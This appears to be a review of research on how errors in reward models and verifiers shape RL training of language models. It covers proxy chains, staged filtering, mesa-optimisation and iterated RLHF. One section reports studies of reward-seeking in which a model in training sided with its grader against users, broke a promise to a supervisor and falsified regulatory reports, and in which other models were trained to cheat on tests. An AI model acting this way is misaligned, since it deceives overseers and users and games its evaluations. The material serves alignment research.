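A wrong answer that works on 60% of questions becomes more common while the model's acceptance rate is below 60%, and less common after that. One that works on every question always becomes more common, but one that works on only a single question becomes less common almost from the start.

Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 multiplication questions. The verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each question, so its error rate never changed. They varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers on average. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when every question had a different wrong answer, and true accuracy was 97%. When all the questions shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% and true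 accuracy was 84%. Sharing the wrong answer made no difference when each question had its own copy of the model.

The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is not reliable evidence of amplification, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%. But at three times the learning rate, accepted errors increased in all ten runs. At still higher rates, even errors confined to one question increased. More sharing led to more accepted errors at every learning rate at which training was stable.

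Error counts can therefore be a poor guide to which errors to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors from a verifier. One repair removed a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted on every question, and the other removed scattered errors. The first left the model 8 points more accurate than the second, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate.

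A KL penalty keeps a model closer to the behavior it started with, which doesn't always help. When every question had its own wrong answer, ordinary training nearly eliminated the accepted errors. A strong penalty brought them back to their original share and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that earlier studies disagree because their errors were shared across tasks to different degrees. This fits the two clearest cases. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests for one task is useless for the next. But the hypothesis also implies that errors confined to single tasks should have become rarer in Zhang's runs, and in the Qwen model they held steady.

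### Does the error rate matter at all?

Arunkumar and colleagues also trained models with random errors, which allows a direct comparison. They measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. A verifier that chooses at random has a selection error of 50%. All models started with a true score of 0.73.

| Training verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
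|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 31% | 0.64 |
| Ignores padding | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

Heavy random noise did about as much damage here as the exploitable error and left the models worse than they had started, which conflicts with the view that random errors only slow learning. However, each explanation involves ten features, so when 15% of features are misread, about 80% of explanations contain at least one mistake.

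The verifier that ignored padding ranked explanations more accurately than the noisiest one but did just as much damage. Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that overrate explanations did about 2.3 times as much harm as those that underrate them at the same selection error, after adjusting for steps in which all answers earned the same reward. The verifier that checked only the decision gave no usable signal in 137 of 150 steps, which limited both learning and damage.

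In a repeat of the experiment with different software and a second model, the verifier that ignored padding again did harm in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. But the loss was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The type of verifier error therefore predicts the kind of failure better than it predicts the size of the loss.

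*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, also concludes that the structure of an error determines the kind of effect it has, while its rate determines the size of that effect. False positives that the policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Predictable errors that the policy cannot trigger have limited or gradual effects. In one study, wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy on mathematics by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

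The evidence behind this conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results come from a single run. The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. It compares only the direction of the studies' results, not their size, because their models and training budgets differ so much. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models, and none of those seven trained a model as an agent on long tasks.

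## What happens when proxies are chained or candidates pass several noisy filters?

Each extra link in a chain of proxies adds noise, so the last metric can track the goal poorly even if each proxy closely tracks the one before it. A series of filters has a related problem, because noise accounts for a larger share of the variation in a test's scores among people who have already passed another test than among all applicants.

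Both structures are common. Proxies are chained when developers train a language model on human preferences. Annotators' judgments stand in for the true goal, a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. Candidates pass several filters in hiring, where employers screen CVs before they interview, and in recommender systems, where a fast model narrows a huge catalogue before a slower model ranks what is left.

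### Why correlations multiply along a chain

Let G be the true quality of an answer, H the annotators' judgement of it and R the reward model's score, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With linear links,

H = ρ₁G + e₁

R = ρ₂H + e₂ = ρ₁ρ₂G + ρ₂e₁ + e₂

If both errors are independent of G, the covariance of R and G is ρ₁ρ₂, which is also their correlation because R and G each have variance 1. A third link multiplies this correlation by ρ₃.

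The policy can be the third link because its probabilities imply a score. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy changes an answer's probability from p to a value q proportional to p·e^(r/λ), so λ·log(q/p) equals the reward r plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For an imperfectly trained policy, λ·log(q/p) is still an implied score, and ρ₃ is the correlation between that score and the reward model's.

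| Links of 0.9 | Correlation with the goal | Noise share | True gain from the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.6 |

The gains assume normal distributions. Perfecting one of three links raises the correlation only from 0.73 to 0.81. Correcting every preference label improves only the link between annotators and reward model. Experiments with a gold reward model leave out the link between goal and annotators, so they cannot measure how much that link matters.

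If the links differ, the weakest one usually offers the most room for improvement. A chain whose links have correlations of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has an overall correlation of 0.41. Perfecting one of the strong links raises it to 0.45, but improving the weak one from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it to 0.49.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The multiplication rule fails if a later error is related to an earlier one. In general,

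corr(G, R) = ρ₁ρ₂ + c·√((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

where c is the correlation that remains between G and R among answers with the same human judgement. It can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two links of 0.9 therefore guarantee only that the overall correlation is between 0.62 and 1, and for three such links the lower limit is 0.22. Two links of 0.7 do not even guarantee a positive correlation.

Suppose that the quality (G) and length (L) of a model's answers are independent and each have variance 1. Annotators slightly overrate long answers, so their judgement is H = G + 0.5L, which has a correlation of 0.89 with quality. The reward model exaggerates this preference, and its score is R = G + L. The score has a correlation of 0.95 with the annotators' judgement, which would look excellent in a test on human labels. Multiplying the two correlations predicts a correlation of 0.85 between the score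 and quality, but the actual correlation is 0.71. The score's noise share is therefore 0.5, not the 0.28 implied by multiplication.

In this example, a reward model that ignored length would match quality perfectly but correlate with the annotators at only 0.89. A developer who chose between the two reward models by their agreement with human labels would pick the worse one.

Multiplying correlations also doesn't account for the shape of the error distributions. If the goal's values have a light-tailed distribution, one link with power-law errors can eliminate all the gain from extreme selection, even if its correlation is 0.99 and every other link is perfect.

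### How a filter uses up true variation

When a firm keeps only high scorers, the remaining applicants differ less in ability, so they are harder to tell apart. The size of this effect follows from the variance of a truncated normal distribution.

Measure scores in standard deviations from the average. Suppose the firm keeps a fraction α of its applicants, those who score above z. Their average score is i = φ(z)/α, where φ is the normal density, and integration by parts gives an average squared score of 1 + zi. The variance of their scores is therefore

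1 + zi − i² = 1 − k, where k = i(i − z)

For the top 10%, z is 1.28, i is 1.755 and k is 0.83, so the scores retain only 17% of their original variance.

Ability loses less. If Var(G) = 1 and the error is independent and normal, a part of ability with variance 1 − s follows the score, and a remainder with variance s is independent of it. Selection shrinks only the part that follows the score, so

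Var(G | kept) = (1 − s)(1 − k) + s = 1 − (1 − s)k

With s = 0.5, the variance of ability among the top 10% is 0.585. Suppose these applicants take a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's and have the same variance, 1. Noise then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.585) = 0.63 of the variance in their second scores, compared with 0.5 among all applicants.

| Noise share among all applicants | Variance of ability left in the top 10% | Noise share of an equally noisy second test |
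|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Noise accounts for a larger share of the score differences among the remaining candidates when the first test is more accurate, because an accurate test removes most of the real differences. This range restriction makes an interview look worse when it follows a better written test.

Mild selection causes most of the rise. When s = 0.5, keeping the top half raises the second test's noise share to 0.59. Keeping the top 1% raises it to 0.65, and no cut-off can raise it above 0.67. The firm would have to reduce the second test's error variance from 1 to 0.585 to bring the noise share back to 0.5 after keeping the top 10%. Averaging two repetitions would be enough if each repetition redraws all the error.

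### Reuse the old score, take a fresh one, or combine them?

In 1951 the statistician William Cochran analysed selection in stages, which plant breeders use when they discard most varieties after a first trial and grow the rest again.

Suppose a firm wants to select 1% of a large pool. It keeps the top 10% on a test with a noise share of 0.5, then the top 10% of those. The table compares ways to make the second cut, assuming normal distributions and independent errors.

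| Second cut | Tests per 1,000 applicants | Average ability of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First score again | 1,000 | 1.88 |
| Fresh score alone | 1,100 | 2.08 |
| Average of both scores | 1,100 | 2.17 |
| (Everyone takes both tests) | 2,000 | 2.18 |
| (Perfect metric) | | 2.67 |

Using the first score again for a second cut is the same as making a single, stricter cut. A score from a new test does better, because people who were lucky on the first test are no more likely than others to be lucky on the second. But the first score still has a correlation of 0.38 with ability among those who passed, so averaging the two scores does better still, and it requires no further testing.

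Selecting on the average of both scores does almost as well as testing everyone twice, with 45% fewer tests, because only about 3% of the applicants who would reach the top 1% on both tests combined miss the top 10% on the first. But the first cut can be too strict. If the firm first keeps the top 2% and then half of those, it needs only 1,020 tests, but average ability drops to 2.09.

Each cut also permanently removes the applicants who fail it. An applicant exactly at the border of the top 1% in ability has a 30% chance of failing the first cut.

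The benefit shrinks if the tests share errors. If half of each test's error variance were common to both, average ability would rise only to 2.01, even if everyone took both tests. If all of it were common, the second score would be a copy of the first. Two AI graders that are both biased toward long answers have this problem, because the answers that pass the first grader are already longer than average, and the second grader then favours the longest of them.

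Each additional filter helps less than the one before. Among the 1% of candidates with the highest average on two independent tests, noise accounts for 72% of the variance in scores on a third, equally noisy test.

### When training produces another optimiser

In the chain from goal to policy, the policy was only something that training fits to a score. But a trained system may itself search for actions that achieve some goal, and this goal can differ from the score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced a vocabulary for this situation. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to adjust the system, such as the average reward, is the base objective. If the trained system searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that do well by an objective represented inside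 it, it is a mesa-optimiser, and that objective is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

A system can be good at something without being an optimiser in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which does no searching itself but keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would.

In this vocabulary, outer alignment concerns the gap between the designers' intention and the base objective, and inner alignment the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The errors of annotators, reward models and verifiers are all part of the outer gap, so an inner gap can remain even if the reward is exactly right.

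In an example from the same paper, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things behave identically and earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first agent still finds a door, while the second still navigates skilfully but goes to a red object.

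The reward in this example contains no noise, so measuring it more accurately would not help. Training can favour one goal over the other only through reward, and both goals earn the same reward in every training maze. The correlation between "reaches a door" and "reaches something red" is 1 during training but can take any value afterwards, so a high correlation in training does not limit the later loss.

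Adding mazes in which the two goals conflict helps. If 1% of the training mazes have blue doors, an agent that heads for red things gets on average 0.01 less reward than one that heads for doors. Random verifier errors then mainly slow learning by shrinking this difference. With a Youden index of 0.6, it falls from 0.01 to 0.006.

When the reward does not distinguish between goals, other properties of the training must determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents from over 100 training pipelines, each with one or more tasks learned in sequence. They tested the agents in more than 250 environments unlike those in training and found that salient features drove how their behaviour generalised.

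Hubinger and colleagues argue from theory and examples, including an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet some people choose to have no children and pursue other goals. The researchers offer this only as an illustration and concede that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood.

### Models that side with their grader

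A test with blue doors exposes an agent that heads for red things, but not one that works out what the grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards and then does it, because that agent would head for the blue door too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The definition does not require the model to be a mesa-optimiser, and it covers models that value reward for its own sake as well as those that seek it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

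Errors in the grader can favour reward-seeking. Suppose a grader departs from the developer's intention in a predictable way on 5% of tasks. A model that always does what the developer intends loses the reward on those tasks, while a competent reward-seeker earns it. Removing the errors makes the two models' rewards equal, so training stops favouring reward-seeking but doesn't select against it. Random errors don't give a reward-seeker this advantage.

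A model that follows the developer behaves the same as one that follows the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of a model conflicting information about these preferences by continuing to train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer loops, while in the other's the preferences are swapped.

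If R is the share of programs with list comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit R(grader wants them, users don't) − logit R(users want them, grader doesn't)

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The grader and users must have opposing preferences. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that the others wanted the same. A model that writes list comprehensions because the grader likes them might then believe that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

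To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in almost every comparison. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader.

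They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law at later stages. Its responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

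The method also works for choices that matter more than coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

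| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

At the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test of honesty alone could have missed this, because the same model kept its promise 91% of the time under one set of beliefs. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

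Training a model to exploit its grader makes it shift further towards the coding style the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points compared with 2, so the effect varies a lot in size between models.

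Training with a verifier does not always make a model more reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

### Does more varied training help?

The usual remedy when an agent learns the wrong goal, as with the blue doors, is more variety in training. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, suggests that this variety can also make reward-seeking more likely.

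In the model, a system attempts a task either by reasoning about the reward or by using skills specific to the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use, and training makes the more successful approach more common. What the system learns in one environment partly carries over to others. The habit of asking what the grader checks may be useful in all of them, unlike a trick that works on only one type of puzzle.

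Suppose improvements in reward-seeking carry over at 10% strength to every other environment, while improvements in task-specific skills don't carry over at all. With equal training in each of 100 environments, reward-seeking improves 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as it would from one environment's training alone. It can then become dominant even if it was rare at first. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments were needed for it to become dominant, and the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

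This result assumes that reasoning about the reward raises success on average from the start and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a system that reasons about the reward. The essay calls these simplifications unrealistic and proposes testing them on small, purpose-built models. One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning reward-seeking, which would not be worthwhile if the skill depended on already being good at each task. Arithmetic also carries over well, as noted in the comments, so variety also favours general skills unrelated to the grader.

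Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. If developers could measure these pressures during a run, they could tell whether reward-seeking was spreading because the grader makes exploitable errors or because the behavior carries over from other tasks. A more accurate grader would address only the first cause.

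## Does re-measuring between rounds close the gap?

Re-measuring narrows the gap if the new labels remove more error than the next round of optimisation exploits. In experiments with reward models, new labels narrowed the gap but did not close it. Metrics that stay fixed, or are retrained only on their own scores, often become less accurate as the policy changes.

A reward model is trained on outputs from the policy before optimisation, so it is least reliable on outputs that this policy almost never produced. Suppose the reward model overrates a kind of bad answer that this policy produces once in 100,000 answers. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 answers, so there is only a 2% chance that it includes one of this kind. Optimisation can raise the probability of such answers to 1 in 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.8 nats from the original policy. A second set of 1,000 comparisons,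 taken from the new policy, would then contain about 200 of them, enough for the reward model to learn that they are bad.

In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers re-measure between rounds by collecting preferences on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model. They then train the policy again and repeat.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

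Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million parameters and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. They then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

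They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Everything pooled |
| Reward | Latest proxy, the mean or minimum score of all proxies so far, or a proxy with averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies |
| Starting policy | Original, latest, or a blend | Original |

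With pooled data and a restarted policy, the proxy and gold rewards moved closer together over the rounds, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. Wolf and colleagues plot this narrowing but do not give a figure for each round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold reward became negative, while that of restarted policies in the fourth round stayed positive however the data were combined. For most methods, gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up.

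Pooling also gives the fourth-round proxy 4,000 comparisons to train on instead of 1,000. But proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

Average rewards can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards. The mismatch shrank as the policy's outputs became more like the proxy's training data, then grew again as they moved past it. This happened in every round, most rapidly in the first.

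### Which choices carry early errors forward?

The policy that each round started from mattered most. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With data sampled the same way, restarted policies improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the continued policy's outputs. Correcting the reward model does little to help if the policy no longer produces better answers for it to reward.

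Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting avoids the problem but discards anything useful the policy had learned.

Continuing from the previous round's policy can work if each round stops early enough. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a text game about household tasks. Each round used 10,000 playthroughs to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps instead of the finished result. The labels were based on whether the Llama model completed the game. Each new policy continued from the last one, with a KL penalty for moving away from it. Success on 134 unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1% over three rounds, though the last gain amounts to three games.

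Success levelled off within each round, and retraining the reward model let it rise again. When one run continued past 400 steps, success fell from 82% to 70% while the process reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising too, so they did not reveal the drop in success.

A fresh comparison cannot detect a trait that both answers share, because a preference label depends only on the difference between them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports an experiment with pooled data and a restarted policy, where the original preference labels favoured an unwanted trait. Early rounds pushed the trait's frequency towards 100%, so the next round's comparisons mostly paired two answers that both had it. Adding these comparisons diluted the original bias, and later rounds amplified the trait less, but the policy's answers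 also improved less. Comparing new answers with some from the original policy would give evaluators a chance to reject the trait directly.

### Verifiers that meet a stronger generator

An unchanged verifier can miss more errors as the model it checks improves, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without access to the correct solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

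*Checking the Checkers* cites these figures as evidence that verifier errors shift during training, but the figures compare two different generators at one point in time, and no model was being trained. Question difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems on which every generator made at least one mistake, and difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers caught errors. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, whereas strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

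A verifier's Youden index cannot exceed the rate at which it rejects wrong answers, so for Qwen3-32B's answers it is at most 0.17. Suppose the weaker generator is right 40% of the time, the stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer. Discarding the answers it rejects then cuts the share of wrong answers from 60% to 32% for the weaker generator, but only from 20% to 17% for the stronger one.

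Other experiments did follow a verifier through training. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that a frozen process reward model was accurate at first but became less so as the policy trained. Reward models that kept learning from the policy's latest solutions, with a reliable check of the final answers, became more accurate. One that started untrained and learned only from current solutions led to a better policy than one first trained on 500,000 examples from other models. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved, and that freezing the verifier lowered performance on all five benchmarks.

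The decline does not always occur. In *Checking the Checkers*, the share of newly credited criteria that medical answers did not meet rose from 39% at first to 65% later with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. The false positives in Zhang's leaky test suites did not grow either. The survey calls the shift a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a reference solution.

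### Re-measuring with the same faulty instrument

Retraining a metric on data it labelled itself can repeat its errors. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested this with an image model that judges its own outputs. The policy trained against the judge for five rounds of 2,000 steps, with the judge frozen during each round. Between rounds, the judge trained on the latest outputs, using its own labels. Each update briefly raised the judge's rank correlation with a panel of outside judges, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

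Correct labels can also be too one-sided for a reward model to learn much from them. Once a policy solves an easy question nine times out of ten, a fresh batch contains few wrong answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) counters this by weighting each answer by how rare its outcome is. For this question, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9, so the two groups have equal total influence.

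### A recommender that changes its user

Deploying an optimised system can also change what there is to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommender whose metric has no random noise but has one incorrect parameter.

Content is a single number, and the user's original preference is 0.2. After t recommendations, the user's declared preference is

(0.2a + sum of the recommendations so far) / (a + t)

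The recommender first shows the number 0. After each round t, the user says whether the number should be higher or lower, and the recommender moves it that way by ω/t, where ω is a step size the designer has to choose. Recent content gradually displaces the user's original preference, and does so faster when a is small. After 100 rounds, the original preference has a weight of 33% if a = 50 and under 5% if a = 5.

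A recommendation x is worth

1 / (0.00001 + (0.2 − x)²)

so one that misses by 0.002 is worth about 71,000 and one that misses by 0.04 about 620. The metric calculates the result with a = 50, but the true value is 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between metric and goal.

| Step size | Chosen because it maximises | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | the metric | 986 |
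| 0.31 | the goal | 56,539 |

With independent normal errors, a correlation of 0.8 would secure 80% of the gain that a perfect metric offers. Here the winner achieves less than 2% of the best available score. (The scores fit an average over 100 rounds, measured against the original preference. The printed formula instead gives a total measured against the declared preference, which would exceed two million for the first step size.)

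The first few rounds explain the failure. The opening recommendation of 0 pulls the user's declared preference down to 0.167, not the 0.196 predicted by the metric. With a step size of 0.19, the recommender then jumps to 0.19, and the user asks for less. The two converge at about 0.16, whereas the metric predicts about 0.198. The larger step size overshoots at first, which compensates for the opening 0, and the user and recommender both settle near 0.2.

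Asking this user again after 100 rounds would not expose the error, because the user now wants about 0.16 and gets it. To detect it, a developer would have to compare the first response with the metric's prediction, or measure satisfaction against the user's original preference. Testing on historical data also misses the problem, because that data does not change in response to the recommender.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems. They suggest that feedback loops may produce heavy-tailed errors, which would make hard selection more dangerous, but they call this part of their argument speculative.

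### When does the gap shrink?

Let g be the proxy gap at the end of a round. Re-measuring removes a fraction c of it, and the next round of optimisation finds new errors that add n. The next gap is

(1 − c)g + n

This is smaller than g only if

n < c·g

Re-measuring therefore narrows the gap only if it removes more error than optimisation adds. If c and n stay constant, the gap approaches n/c. The table starts from a gap of 10 and assumes that each re-measurement removes half of it.

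| Re-measurements | New error always 1 | New error always 6 | New error starts at 1 and grows by 20% per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 6.2 |

In the first case, as in the results of Wolf and colleagues, early gains are large but a gap remains. The last case looks similar for the first few rounds, but then the gap widens again. New error could grow like this if the policy becomes more capable while its evaluators do not. Four successful rounds therefore do not establish that the gap will keep shrinking.

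The gap disappears only if the new error shrinks too. If that error is always a fraction h of the current gap, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − c + h, so the gap goes to zero when h is less than c.

Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem with a related requirement. Under this theorem, repeated retraining converges on a reward model that further retraining would not change, provided that the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly. The last condition generally fails in reinforcement learning, because a small change in reward can make a very different policy optimal. Even when retraining converges, it does not remove errors that the evaluators share with the reward model. For these errors c is zero, and it is nearly zero when a judge labels its own data.

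The experiments' design choices affect both c and n. Collecting more labels from the latest policy raises c, and using independent evaluators extends c to errors that the old metric could not detect. Shorter rounds lower n because the policy moves less far from the labeled outputs. Discarding old data can raise n because the reward model may lose earlier corrections.

### Which evidence distinguishes the cases?

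A developer can estimate c and n with trusted measurements of the true objective on samples of outputs. At the end of a round, comparing these measurements with the old metric's scores gives the old metric's gap. The developer then retrains the metric without the sampled outputs and scores them again to find the gap that remains. A third measurement, after the next round of optimisation, shows how much error is new. If the three gaps are 10, 5 and 6, c is 5/10 = 0.5 and n is 6 − 5 = 1. The rounds must apply similar selection pressure, since a gap can also shrink because the policy trained less.

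*Checking the Checkers* similarly recommends that researchers report a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and track a trusted reward alongside the training reward.

The training reward cannot replace these measurements, since it can rise while true accuracy falls, as Moya and colleagues showed.

A falling accuracy score for the verifier can mislead as well. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers tasks with several requirements and a verifier that checks only one of them. Suppose a program must be both correct and fast, and the verifier checks correctness. A common audit measures how often the verifier scores a successful program above a failed one. If q is the share of failed programs that are correct but slow, the result is

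(1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

Here A_own is the score against incorrect programs and A_cross is the score against slow ones. Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.5, because the verifier does not assess speed. As the policy learns to write correct programs, q might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, which would lower the audit score from 0.86 to 0.55. A developer who sees only this overall score might retrain the verifier unnecessarily. Comparing successful programs with only the incorrect ones would show that its accuracy is still 0.95.
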